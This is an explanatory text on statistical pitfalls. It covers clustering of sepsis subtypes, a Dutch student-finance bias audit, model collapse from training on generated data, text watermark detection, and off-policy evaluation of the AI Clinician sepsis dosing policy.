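None of these steps checks whether the patients form groups at all. Suppose twelve patients have severity scores of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 12, with no gaps. If we request four groups, the best k-means solution is 1–3, 4–6, 7–9 and 10–12. If we request three, it is 1–4, 5–8 and 9–12, and the patient with a score of 4 moves from the second-mildest group to the mildest. We can't use the sum above to decide which grouping is right, because it keeps shrinking as we add groups (from 15 with three groups to 8 with four) and reaches zero when each patient is in a separate group.

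Units matter too. Here are four patients whom we want to divide into two groups:

| Patient | Heart rate (beats per minute) | Lactate (mmol/L) | Lactate (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 1 | 9 |
| B | 100 | 1 | 9 |
| C | 80 | 6 | 54 |
| D | 100 | 6 | 54 |

The unit used for lactate changes which patients are grouped together. With lactate in mmol/L, the largest difference is the 20 beats per minute in heart rate, so the best split puts A with C and B with D. With lactate in mg/dL, the other common unit, the lactate difference of 45 is the largest, so the best split puts A with B and C with D.

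Analysts usually rescale every variable to the same spread. This is still a choice about what counts as similar, because three overlapping measures of kidney function will then count kidney function three times. Seymour and colleagues found similar groups when they repeated their analysis without the most strongly correlated variables, and again with a 12-hour window. They also say that the choice of variables, the time window and the number of groups could alter the results.

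### Choosing the number of groups

Many studies choose $k$ with an internal measure, which is a score calculated from the clustered data alone. A common one is the *silhouette*. For patient $i$, let $a(i)$ be the average distance to the other members of the same group, and $b(i)$ the average distance to the members of the nearest other group. Then

$$s(i) = \frac{b(i) - a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\, b(i)\}}$$

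A value near 1 means that the patient is well inside a group, 0 means that the patient is on the border between groups, and a negative value means that the patient is closer to another group. Analysts average these values over all patients and often pick the $k$ with the highest average.

On the twelve evenly spaced patients, the average silhouette is 0.57 for two groups, 0.50 for three and 0.45 for four. An analyst who followed the rule would report two subtypes where there are none. The silhouette can only be calculated for two or more groups, so "no subtypes" is never an option. It is therefore a poor test of whether subtypes exist, though it is a reasonable way to rank groupings of the same data.

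Real sepsis data can score lower than this toy example. *Deciphering the impact of sepsis phenotypes on improving clinical outcome predictions*, an analysis of intensive-care patients in China, tested two to eight groups and reported silhouette scores between 0.12 and 0.26. It used three groups, which scored 0.26, after two clinical experts agreed. Scores based on one variable are not directly comparable with scores based on many, but 0.26 means that the typical patient is only modestly closer to their own group than to the nearest other group.

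Seymour and colleagues used consensus k-means, which clusters many random subsets of the patients and records how often each pair lands in the same group. They chose four groups based on group sizes, how cleanly the pairs separated, and whether members of a group landed together more than 80% of the time. Five or six groups brought little statistical gain. Latent class analysis, which models each group as a probability distribution, also favoured four. This makes it less likely that the number results only from using k-means, although both analyses used the same records.

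Some latent class studies do allow for a single group. *Mortality and Causative Pathogens of Sepsis Differ by Molecular Phenotype* fitted models with one to five classes to 1,485 Dutch patients and found that the two-class model fitted best. Its classes matched an earlier two-group scheme well. This is better evidence of distinct groups than a silhouette score, but two bell curves can also fit a single skewed population better than one curve does.

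### Stability under resampling

A grouping that changes whenever we swap a few patients is not worth much. To test this, an analyst can cluster two random samples, apply both results to the same patients and compare them with the *adjusted Rand index*. Of $N$ possible pairs of patients, let the first grouping put $P_1$ pairs together, the second $P_2$, and both of them $T$. The index is

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{T - P_1P_2/N}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_1+P_2) - P_1P_2/N}$$

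The adjusted index is 1 when the groupings are identical and about 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. The twelve patients make 66 pairs. The four-group version puts 12 pairs together and the three-group version 18, with 8 pairs together in both. Both versions also separate 44 pairs, so they agree on 52 of the 66, or 79%. Some of that agreement is expected by chance, and the adjusted index is only 0.40.

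Low stability is a good reason to reject a grouping, but high stability is weak evidence that the groups are real. If thousands of patients had severity scores spread evenly from 0 to 12, k-means with four groups would cut near 3, 6 and 9 in almost every sample, and the index would be close to 1. Hospitals' measuring habits could also produce very stable groups, as annotations did in the chest X-rays. A stronger test is to simulate patients with the same averages and correlations as the real ones but no groups, run the whole procedure on them, and see whether the real data score clearly better.

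### Replication in new patients

Researchers can try to replicate subtypes in two ways. The much more demanding way is to run the clustering from scratch on new patients and check whether similar groups appear. The other is to keep the published cluster centres and assign each new patient to the nearest one. Every patient has a nearest centre, so this second method always assigns patients to the published subtypes, even if the new data contain no similar groups.

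Seymour and colleagues did the harder test by repeating the clustering on 43,086 later visits to the same hospitals. They again found four groups, with similar sizes and clinical features, but mortality was less consistent. In the γ group it was 24% in the first period and 9% in the second, when it was no higher than in the mild α group. Overall mortality fell by far less. The δ patients remained the most likely to die in every dataset, so that part of the finding looks reliable.

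Demerle, Kennedy and colleagues (2020), in *Prospective validation of clinical sepsis phenotypes*, used the easier method to assign 549 new patients at 12 Pennsylvania hospitals to subtypes as they arrived. They classed 27% as α and 25% as β, close to the original shares. The shares were very different in two Dutch intensive care units, where van Amstel and colleagues classed 61% of 522 patients as γ and 36% as δ, leaving only 6 α and 12 β patients.

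Among the Pennsylvania patients who went to intensive care, 38% were α or β, compared with 3% of the Dutch patients, so the difference isn't only that intensive care takes sicker patients. It could also be that the Dutch study used 24 hours of data instead of six, that it used fewer variables, or that Dutch units require patients to be sicker before admitting them. A scheme from emergency departments may not divide intensive-care patients into four useful groups. In February 2025, van Amstel, Rademaker and colleagues, in *Clinical subtypes in critically ill patients with sepsis*, still named the lack of validation across diverse cohorts as an obstacle to using subtypes.

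### Competing schemes on the same patients

Researchers had proposed more than 100 sepsis subtypes by 2023, and they have since proposed more. *Derivation of a novel clinical phenotype of sepsis in critically ill patients* (Zha, Cui and colleagues, September 2026) presents another k-means scheme, built from 25 variables. Studies that find the same number of subtypes may still find different groups. The review *Clinical Sepsis Phenotypes in Critically Ill Patients* describes two studies, from 2015 and 2020, that each found four. The 2015 groups included one with shock, low oxygen and confusion, while the 2020 groups included one with heart trouble and signs of kidney damage.

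Van Amstel and colleagues labelled each Dutch patient under up to four schemes, so the schemes could be compared directly. One is the α-to-δ scheme. Another separates "hyperinflammatory" from "hypoinflammatory" patients using three blood measurements. The other two, Mars (four groups) and SRS (two groups), use gene activity in white blood cells. Van Amstel and colleagues measured agreement with Cramér's V, which is 0 when two sets of labels are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly.

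| Schemes compared | Cramér's V |
|---|---|
| α–δ and SRS | 0.086 |
| α–δ and Mars | 0.091 |
| α–δ and inflammatory | 0.366 |
| Inflammatory and the two gene schemes | 0.351–0.382 |
| Mars and SRS | 0.456 |

On their scale, only a value above 0.5 would have been a strong association. Knowing that a patient is a γ or a δ barely helps predict the gene-based label. This rules out the idea that sepsis has one set of subtypes, which each team found by a different route. Each scheme could still be valid, since blood pressure and gene activity could both be sound ways to divide patients.

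The gene-based schemes may be easier to reconcile. In *A consensus blood transcriptomic framework for sepsis*, Scicluna, Cano-Gamez and colleagues (2025) brought together the teams behind three of them, had each team label the same 1,122 Dutch and British patients, and merged the overlapping labels into three consensus subtypes. To check this, they clustered the patients from scratch and again found that three groups fitted best. Of the patients in the first consensus subtype, 85% fell into the first new cluster, and 94% of the second subtype fell into the second. But 70% of the third subtype also fell into the second cluster, and only 29% into the third. Scicluna and colleagues suggest that this reflects a mixed immune state or a weakness in the new clustering. Another possible explanation is that the boundary between the second and third subtypes depends on the older schemes used to build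 the consensus.

### Useful groups without natural boundaries

Researchers can defend subtypes without claiming that they are natural kinds, meaning categories that exist whether or not anyone defines them. Doctors already treat high blood pressure as a condition, although blood pressure varies smoothly and a committee chose the cut-off. On this view, a label should be judged by whether it leads to better decisions. *Machine learning derivation of four computable 24-h pediatric sepsis phenotypes* cites five requirements consistent with this view: subtypes should be clinically relevant, biologically plausible, distinct from one another, responsive to treatment and reproducible. The α-to-δ scheme has the practical advantage of needing only routine measurements. I think usefulness is the best defence available for subtypes, but it requires evidence about treatment that clustering can't provide.

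Seymour and colleagues looked for such evidence by simulation. They drew patients from three completed trials to simulate 10,000 trials for each scenario, changing only the mix of subtypes. One of the real trials had compared early goal-directed therapy, a package of resuscitation measures, with usual care. When simulations of this trial kept its original mix, none found a benefit and 15% found harm. The share finding a benefit rose to 35% when α patients were the majority, and the share finding harm rose to more than 60% when half the patients were δ.

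The simulation shows how much a trial's result could depend on who enrols, but it contains no new patients. If the δ patients who received the therapy did badly by chance, drawing them more often makes that chance result look firm. A standard test for different treatment effects across subtypes was significant in only one of the three trials, and the researchers, who call the findings exploratory, did not correct for running many tests. However, changing the mix of patients by subtype moved the trial's conclusions more than changing it by severity score, which favours the subtypes.

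Scicluna and colleagues reanalysed a trial of 176 patients and a matched set of 408 others, and found signs that corticosteroids harm patients in the second gene-based consensus subtype. Adding the subtypes to a standard severity score barely improved predictions of death, reclassifying 6 of 241 patients who died and 4 of 881 who survived. A subtype can still guide treatment without improving predictions of death. To show that it does, researchers would have to assign subtypes first, then randomise patients within each one and compare the results.

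*Explainable AI unravels sepsis heterogeneity via coagulation-inflammation profiles for prognosis and stratification* chose its clustering method because the resulting two groups differed most in mortality, 28% against 22%. Some of that difference may come from the selection itself, so measuring its true size requires patients whose data were not used to choose the method.

### A Dutch audit that used clustering to look for bias

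Auditors have also used clustering in their own work. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student-finance agency DUO used a risk score to help decide whom to investigate for falsely claiming to live away from their parents. A simple formula multiplied a factor for type of education by points for age and distance from the parents' address, with a small adjustment, and a score of 60 or more counted as high risk. A 21-year-old living 3 km from their parents got 65 points. The education factor was 1.2 for the lowest vocational courses and 0.8 for university, so this student would score 78 and be labelled high risk on one of those courses, but would score only 52 at university.

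The formula did not include origin, but Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024) reports that vocational students and students from racialised groups were more likely to get the high-risk label. The government apologised in 2024 and announced €61 million in compensation. Auditors often cannot get data on ethnicity because of privacy law, so Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues tested whether clustering could find the disadvantaged students without it in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025).

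Their tool starts with all students in one group. It repeatedly takes the group in which the chosen bias measure varies most, here whether the score marked a student as high risk, and splits it in two by education, age and distance. It keeps a split if at least one half has an average as high as the original group's and neither half is too small. On 214,599 students from 2014, this produced three clusters:

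| Cluster | Students | High risk | Non-European migration background (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: university students | 26% | 3% | 10% |
| 2: mostly higher professional education | 57% | 19% | 17% |
| 3: more vocational students, living nearer their parents | 16% | 50% | 41% |

Because the tool is designed to find groups with different rates, an ordinary significance test on the same students would produce too many false alarms about bias. Holstege and colleagues therefore built the clusters on 80% of the students and tested them on the other 20%, with a stricter threshold to account for running several tests. In their simulations, the two precautions together prevented false alarms. The rate in cluster 3 was 49%, compared with 14% for everyone else.

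The result is less of a discovery than it looks, because the tool grouped students by the same three characteristics that the formula used, so the clusters were almost bound to differ in their scores. An auditor could have learned from the formula that vocational students living near their parents scored high. The evidence of indirect discrimination came from the last column of the table, which Holstege and colleagues estimated from national statistics on students' origins. An earlier audit had used such statistics, so they already knew which disparity to look for. They present the clusters as a starting point for human experts and say that the tool alone can't establish discrimination. The tool may be more useful when a model uses hundreds of variables and nobody can read its rule.

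The choice of bias measure also limits the findings. The OECD's catalogue entry *Unsupervised bias scan tool* lists error rates among the measures a user of such software can choose in advance. Holstege and colleagues instead used the share of students marked as high risk, because DUO had manually reviewed only 3,179 students. The audit therefore shows which students were more likely to be marked as high risk, but not how often those markings were wrong.

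The auditors' clusters are open to the same questions as the sepsis subtypes. Testing on held-out students confirms the difference between the clusters, but does not show that a new run would produce the same ones. A run on 2019 data gave two clusters instead of three, probably because few university students still received the grant. The high-risk cluster again consisted mostly of vocational students living near home. The tool also treated distance bands as unordered categories, so it counted a student 1 km from home as equally different from one 3 km away and one 300 km away. The smallest cluster size Holstege and colleagues tried for 2014 was 5,000, so a badly treated group of 3,000 students could not have appeared as its own cluster.

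## Generative models trained on generated data

Generative models can also miss small groups, because a finite sample of text or images may contain none of the rarest cases. If a developer trains a new model on a sample that another model produced, the new model cannot learn what the sample left out. When this happens generation after generation, the models can decline, which researchers call *model collapse*.

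*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) divides model collapse into two stages. In early collapse, a model loses information about the rare cases in the tails of the data. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

### A language model trained on its predecessor's text

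Shumailov and colleagues first fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia text. They cut the text into blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and had the model generate the next 64 tokens after each block, which gave them an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on this dataset, used that model to generate another, and continued to generation 9. They repeated the whole experiment five times.

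They tested every generation on the same human-written text and measured its *perplexity*. A perplexity of 34 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 34 equally likely tokens. OPT-125m scored 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after training on the real text. Models trained on generated text scored 20 to 28 points higher than 34, which is worse, but they had still learned much of the task. In a second version, they included a random 10% of the original text in each round of training, and the degradation was minor. They also trained these models for ten passes through the data instead of five, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the real text.

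The researchers then used the model trained on real text to score the output of later generations. This model assigned high probability to a growing share of that output, but later generations also produced some passages that it would almost never have generated. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the generation 9 model produced text about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

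This is only indirect evidence that rare content disappears first, because nobody counted particular rare words or facts. The models also generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so favours common phrasing even in a single generation.

### Why variety shrinks

Suppose a word occurs once in a corpus of $M$ words, and a model learns every word's frequency exactly. If the model writes a new corpus of $M$ words, it leaves that word out with probability $(1 - 1/M)^M$, or about 37% for large $M$. For a word that occurred ten times, the probability is about 0.005%. A model trained on the new corpus gives any missing word a frequency of zero, so the word can't come back.

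Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, proved that a word with $\lambda$ occurrences in the original corpus survives $k$ rounds with probability at least $1 - e^{-\lambda/k}$. After ten rounds, that probability is at least 9.5% for a word that occurred once, 63% for ten occurrences and 99.9% for a hundred.

The simplest case with continuous data is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. We draw $n$ values from it and fit a new normal distribution by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. The fitted mean is the sample average $\bar{x}$, and the fitted variance is

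$$\hat{\sigma}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \bar{x})^2$$

This tends to be too small, because the sample average is always at least as close to the sample, in total squared distance, as the true mean is. The exact relation is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \bar{x})^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \mu)^2 - n(\bar{x} - \mu)^2$$

The first sum on the right has an expected value of $n\sigma^2$. The average of $n$ values has a variance of $\sigma^2/n$, so the last term has an expected value of $\sigma^2$. Subtracting and dividing by $n$ gives

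$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{\sigma}^2] = \frac{n-1}{n}\,\sigma^2$$

With 100 samples, the expected variance of the fit is 99% of the original. If we now sample from the fit and repeat, we lose another 1% each time, so after $k$ generations

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_k^2] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^k \sigma_0^2$$

After 100 generations, $0.99^{100}$ leaves about 37% of the original variance.

Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ removes this bias but does not prevent collapse. Shumailov and colleagues proved their theorem for the corrected version, and when Suresh and colleagues ran 25 such sequences with 100 samples per round, the spread went to zero in all of them. This happens because each round multiplies the variance by a random factor. Suppose the factor is 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. Its average is 1, but one rise and one fall together multiply the variance by 0.75. With the corrected formula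 and 100 samples, the average variance over many runs never falls, but a typical run keeps only about 36% of its variance after 100 generations. With maximum likelihood, a typical run keeps about 13%, while the average is 37%. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that collapse should be judged by a single run, since a developer of large models can't afford to train many sequences and average them.

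The speed of the loss depends heavily on $n$. With a million samples per round, the expected loss over 100 generations is about 0.01%. Sampling error alone therefore causes loss only slowly when datasets are large, but even a huge corpus may contain only a handful of documents that mention a rare disease.

### Replacing data or adding to it

In the calculation above, each generation discards everything that came before. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested what happens when developers keep the original data and add each generation's output to it. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. The error on test stories rose each round when generated stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when generated stories were added to the old ones. Adding stories also gave the models more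 data, so the researchers tried replacing the old stories with a wholly generated set as large as the accumulated one. The models still got worse, but more slowly than with the smaller replacement sets.

For a linear model, they could calculate the error exactly. Let $d$ be the number of input variables, $T$ the number of examples added each round and $\sigma^2$ the noise in the answers. After $n$ rounds, the errors are

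$$E_{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\, n \qquad\qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}$$

In round $i$, the new data makes up $1/i$ of the collection, so its noise adds $1/i^2$ times the initial squared error. The total never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64, times the initial error. After 100 rounds, the error is 100 times its initial value if new data replaces the old, and 1.63 times if the data accumulates. The normal distribution behaves similarly. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) cites a formula from earlier work by which accumulating 100 samples per round keeps 98.4% of the expected variance, however many rounds are run.

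A model's error can stay bounded while its outputs lose detail. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained image models on photographs of faces. When data accumulated, the generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and other accessories seemed to disappear, and the test error slowly rose. Their experiment on stories has a different limitation, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories. Later models kept matching those stories, but this doesn't show that they kept matching human writing.

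Both formulas assume that no new human data arrives after the first round. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) studies normal distributions fitted to a growing collection in which every new batch mixes real and generated samples, with no labels to show which are which. It proves that the fit converges to the truth for any fixed share of real data above zero, but convergence slows once more than half of each batch is generated. If most of each batch is real, halving the squared error takes about twice as much data. If 90% is generated, the paper's equations imply that it takes about 32 times as much.

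### Eight definitions of collapse

Some papers reach much more pessimistic conclusions. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a result called strong model collapse, in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. Part of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) read 28 papers and found eight definitions, including any increase in error, error that grows without limit, vanishing variance and the loss of rare data.

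In one image experiment, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues interpreted the same graph as showing that collapse had been avoided, because the error had stopped rising. Both descriptions are accurate. A buyer who reads that a model "does not collapse" needs to know which definition the developer used, since a doubled error could be unacceptable in a medical product.

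### Which assumptions match current practice

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the replacement experiments differ from the way large developers train their models. The main differences are these:

| Replacement experiments | Large developers |
|---|---|
| Delete the old data after each round | Keep old data and add more |
| Keep the dataset the same size | Used 1.4 trillion tokens for Llama 1 and 15 trillion for Llama 3 |
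| Add no new human data | Collect new web pages, some of them human-written |
| Train on whatever the last model wrote | Select and filter the text |

They conclude that average error is unlikely to rise catastrophically, but they expect some rare data to disappear and say nobody knows how much will.

Deliberately adding generated text to training data can even help. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) reports results from more than 1,000 language models trained at Meta on different mixtures. On large datasets, a mixture of one third web pages rewritten by a model and two thirds ordinary web pages reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster than ordinary web pages alone. Training on rewritten pages alone brought no such gain, and training on generated textbooks alone was clearly worse than training on web pages. This is good evidence about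 a single round of training on generated text, with models of up to 3 billion parameters, but the study did not train further models on the new models' output. Its main measure was average perplexity, which is a poor guide to rare cases.

Filtering is another way that practice differs from the accumulation experiments, and it can increase the loss of variance. If we sample from a normal distribution and keep the half of the values closest to the average, we lose 86% of the variance, compared with 1% from refitting on 100 samples. Qiao and colleagues proved that repeatedly selecting samples near a preferred target drives the variance to zero even when data accumulates. Their example is a hospital that checks synthetic records against its own patients and discards records that would have been typical elsewhere. In their experiments, comparing the records with a reference built jointly by several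 institutions reduced the loss. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) also found that whether filtering helps depends partly on the verifier's bias.

### What an audit should check

For each source of training data, an auditor should first establish when the developer collected it, which person or model wrote it, which filters it passed and whether the developer still has the human original. A label of "human" or "generated" is too crude for a rewritten web page, which has a person's facts in a model's words. Outsiders often can't trace any of this from public documents. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) limits its table of training data to models whose sources are explicitly stated. The auditor will therefore usually need the developer's own records.

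Rare cases need to be tested separately because a model's overall error rate can fall while its error rate on rare cases rises. Suppose 1% of patients have a rare condition. A new model raises the error rate on them from 10% to 50% and lowers it on everyone else from 5% to 4.5%. The overall error rate still falls, from 5.05% to 4.96%. An auditor can detect this by listing the important rare cases in advance and collecting enough human-made examples of each to score them separately.

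The auditor should also check how often rare cases appear in a generative model's output. If a case should turn up once in 1,000 outputs, a sample of 10,000 should contain about 10 examples. Finding only 5 could easily be chance, but finding 50 instead of 100 in a sample of 100,000 would be strong evidence that the model produces the case too rarely.

Counting the examples in each category is still not enough, as Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) found with small pictures of clothing in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The researchers had added noise to the generated data between rounds, which pushed other items into the "bag" category while scattering the real bags,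 so the loss did not show in the total. An auditor therefore needs to look at the examples inside a category as well as its size. Synthetic examples of under-represented people need particular care, because participants in *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (2025) reported that data generated to reflect an identity often lacked nuance and depth.

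All these comparisons need a fixed set of human-made data. In the normal-distribution example, comparing each generation with the one before shows an expected loss of 1%, which is easy to dismiss, but comparing generation 100 with the original shows a loss of 63%. *SIGMA* (2026) freezes its evaluation for this reason, so that any measured drift comes from the model. However, a fixed set can leak into training data, and it becomes dated as language changes. The auditor can keep it private and add newer human-made sets alongside it.

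### Limits of detectors and watermarks

If the records are missing, an auditor might try to recognise generated text from the text itself. Turgeman and Tirer describe reliable detection as an open problem. Even a fairly good detector makes many mistakes on a large corpus. Suppose 10% of the documents are generated, and the detector flags 90% of those and 5% of the human-written ones. It flags 13.5% of the corpus, and a third of the flagged documents are human-written. If the detector tends to mistake unusual writing for machine writing, deleting the flagged documents could remove the tails the developer wants to protect.

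The same detector is more useful for estimating the overall share of generated text. With 13.5% flagged, we can estimate the true share as $(13.5 - 5)/(90 - 5)$, or 10%. This estimate depends on the two error rates, which may be wrong for text from a newer model.

A watermark is a hidden pattern that a generator adds to its output. One kind uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary in half at each step and slightly raises the probability of the words in one half. About 50% of the words in ordinary text would come from the favored halves, compared with perhaps 60% in marked text. In a passage of 1,000 words, that difference is more than six standard deviations, which is very unlikely to occur by chance. In 100 words, it is only two standard deviations, so a search through millions of short passages would produce many false alarms.

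Paraphrasing or translating text can weaken its watermark, and people who run an open-weight model on their own computers can usually leave the watermark out. The absence of a watermark is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote the text, but finding one in a long passage is good evidence that a model did.

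## A sepsis treatment policy judged from past records

Doctors treating sepsis must decide, often several times a day, how much intravenous fluid to give and whether to add a vasopressor, a drug that tightens the blood vessels to raise blood pressure. The wrong dose of either can do harm, and doctors vary widely in what they give. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) used reinforcement learning to derive a dosing policy from hospital records. The policy had never been used to treat anyone, so its claimed advantage over doctors was calculated from the records of patients whom doctors had treated.

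### How the AI Clinician learned its policy

The researchers called their system the AI Clinician. They developed it on 17,083 admissions to five intensive care units at a Boston teaching hospital, keeping 20% of them for testing. They then tested the final version on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American units. They set up the learning problem as follows:

- A state describes a patient over four hours. The researchers recorded 48 variables for each period and sorted the periods into 750 states with k-means, the method also used to find sepsis subtypes.
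- An action combines one of five fluid doses with one of five vasopressor doses, which gives 25 choices.
- The reward is +100 if the patient survives for 90 days and −100 if not, with nothing in between. The other 128 units had no 90-day records, so there the researchers used survival in hospital.

The researchers counted how often each action led from one state to another in the Boston records, ignoring transitions that occurred fewer than five times. They then used a standard algorithm, with a discount factor of 0.99, to find the action with the highest expected return in each state.

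For the 128 units, Komorowski and colleagues estimated an average return of 56.9 for the doctors and 84.5 for the AI Clinician. The AI Clinician would have given less fluid and used vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with the doctors' 17%. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. Imperial College London, where several of the researchers worked, publicized the results in an article by Wighton, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*.

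We can convert an average return into a rough death rate. If a share $m$ of patients die, the return without discounting is $100(1-m) - 100m$, so a return of 84.5 implies a death rate of about 8%. Discounting makes the implied rate lower. The recorded hospital mortality in these units was 16.4%. Halving that rate by changing the doses of two familiar treatments would be extraordinary, so there is good reason to check the estimate closely.

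### What held-out patients can't show

We can check a model's predictions of who will die against the records of held-out patients, but a treatment policy makes no such predictions. Suppose a patient received a litre of fluid and died, and the policy would have recommended a small amount of fluid and a vasopressor. The record doesn't show whether the patient would have lived under the recommended treatment. Later entries in the record are also less relevant, because that treatment would have led to different blood pressures and different later decisions. The lender in the first section had the same gap in its data, since it never made the ordinary loans that would have tested its forecast.

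*Off-policy evaluation* tries to estimate the value of one policy from data that another policy produced. The alternative, letting an untested policy learn by trial and error on patients, would be unethical.

### Importance sampling

The usual approach is *importance sampling*, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembles what the new policy would have done. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, write the estimate for $N$ patients as

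$$\hat{V} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n R_n, \qquad w_n = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $R_n$ is the return for patient $n$. At each step $t$, $\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the new policy would choose the treatment the patient received, and $\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that doctors would choose it in that state. The weight $w_n$ is the product of the ratios $\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t) / \pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)$ over the patient's whole stay.

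Suppose the new policy always recommends the same action in a given state, and doctors have a 60% chance of choosing that action at each of ten steps, independently of the other steps. The chance that a patient's treatment matches the policy throughout is $0.6^{10}$, or 0.6%, so about 60 of 10,000 patients match. Each of them has a weight of $(1/0.6)^{10}$, or about 165, and everyone else has a weight of zero. If 12 of the 60 die, the estimated mortality is 20%, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 30%. If the estimate could use all 10,000 outcomes, the margin of error would be less than one percentage point.

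The basic formula can also give impossible answers. If 70 patients match instead of 60, and all of them survive, it returns an average of 116, which is above the maximum score of 100. *Weighted* importance sampling avoids this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by $N$. This introduces some bias, which shrinks as the amount of data grows. Komorowski and colleagues used a weighted version.

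### Effective sample size

The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted patients who would give about as much information as the weighted ones. A common formula is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_n w_n\right)^2}{\sum_n w_n^2}$$

The effective sample size for 60 patients with equal weights is 60. If 59 of them have a weight of 1 and the last has a weight of 59, it is less than 4, because one patient largely determines the result.

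Gottesman and colleagues trained a policy much like the AI Clinician, using the same Boston database and the same numbers of states and actions. Of the 3,855 patients in their test data, an average of only 25 had non-zero weights. These patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched the treatment of only 167 patients throughout their stays.

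Komorowski and colleagues knew about this problem and softened their policy before evaluating it, so that it took the recommended action 99% of the time and some other action 1% of the time. Every patient then gets some weight, but usually very little. In the ten-step example, suppose the 1% is spread evenly over the other 24 actions, and doctors choose each of two other actions 20% of the time. A single disagreement divides a patient's weight by about 800. Around 400 patients would have exactly one disagreement, and their combined weight would be about half that of one patient whose treatment matched the policy at every step.

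### Hidden confounding

A *confounder* is something that influences both the treatment and the outcome. Severity of illness is the obvious one in sepsis. Here is an invented example with 1,000 severe and 1,000 mild cases:

| | Given the drug | Died | Not given the drug | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 800 | 320 (40%) | 200 | 100 (50%) |
| Mild | 100 | 8 (8%) | 900 | 90 (10%) |
| All | 900 | 328 (36%) | 1,100 | 190 (17%) |

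The drug lowers mortality in both severe and mild cases, but patients who got it were twice as likely to die because doctors gave it mainly to severe cases. If the states don't distinguish severe cases from mild ones, importance sampling predicts 17% mortality for a policy of never giving the drug, when the true figure would be 30%. Adding a million records from the same doctors would only narrow the interval around the wrong estimate.

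The AI Clinician's states included many measures of severity, which should reduce this problem. But doctors also act on things they see at the bedside and never record. Gottesman and colleagues stress that no statistical test can prove the data contain every confounder, so someone who knows the disease has to judge whether anything important is missing.

### Bad policies with good scores

The critics' most worrying evidence was that a policy of giving no fluid or vasopressor to anyone could outscore the doctors. In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed to a graph in the original paper where this policy did so in most of the 500 models the researchers had built. Gottesman and colleagues found the same with one of their estimators. They explained that the only records that match the policy throughout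 belong to patients who received neither treatment, and those patients were less ill to begin with.

The AI Clinician's developers, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), replied to Jeter and colleagues within weeks in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They agree that the estimate for the no-treatment policy reflects only the healthiest patients and say that it can't be compared with the other estimates. They argue that their own policy can't have the same bias because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. This shows that the AI Clinician was not simply learning to withhold drugs, but the patients who carried most of the weight in its evaluation may still have been atypical. Reporting the effective sample size and comparing those patients with the rest would have answered the criticism more directly.

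The finding that mortality was lowest when doses matched the recommendation is also weak evidence. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between given and recommended doses for their learned policy and got a U-shaped curve with its lowest point at zero, but a random policy and a no-treatment policy gave similar curves. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, and most recommended doses were close to zero on the scale of the graph, so almost any policy looked best where doses were low. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledge another flaw in their own graph, which averaged the gap over each stay, so a patient who got a litre more than recommended and later a litre less counted as a perfect match. They published a revised version based on total differences, but it still doesn't account for how sick the patients were.

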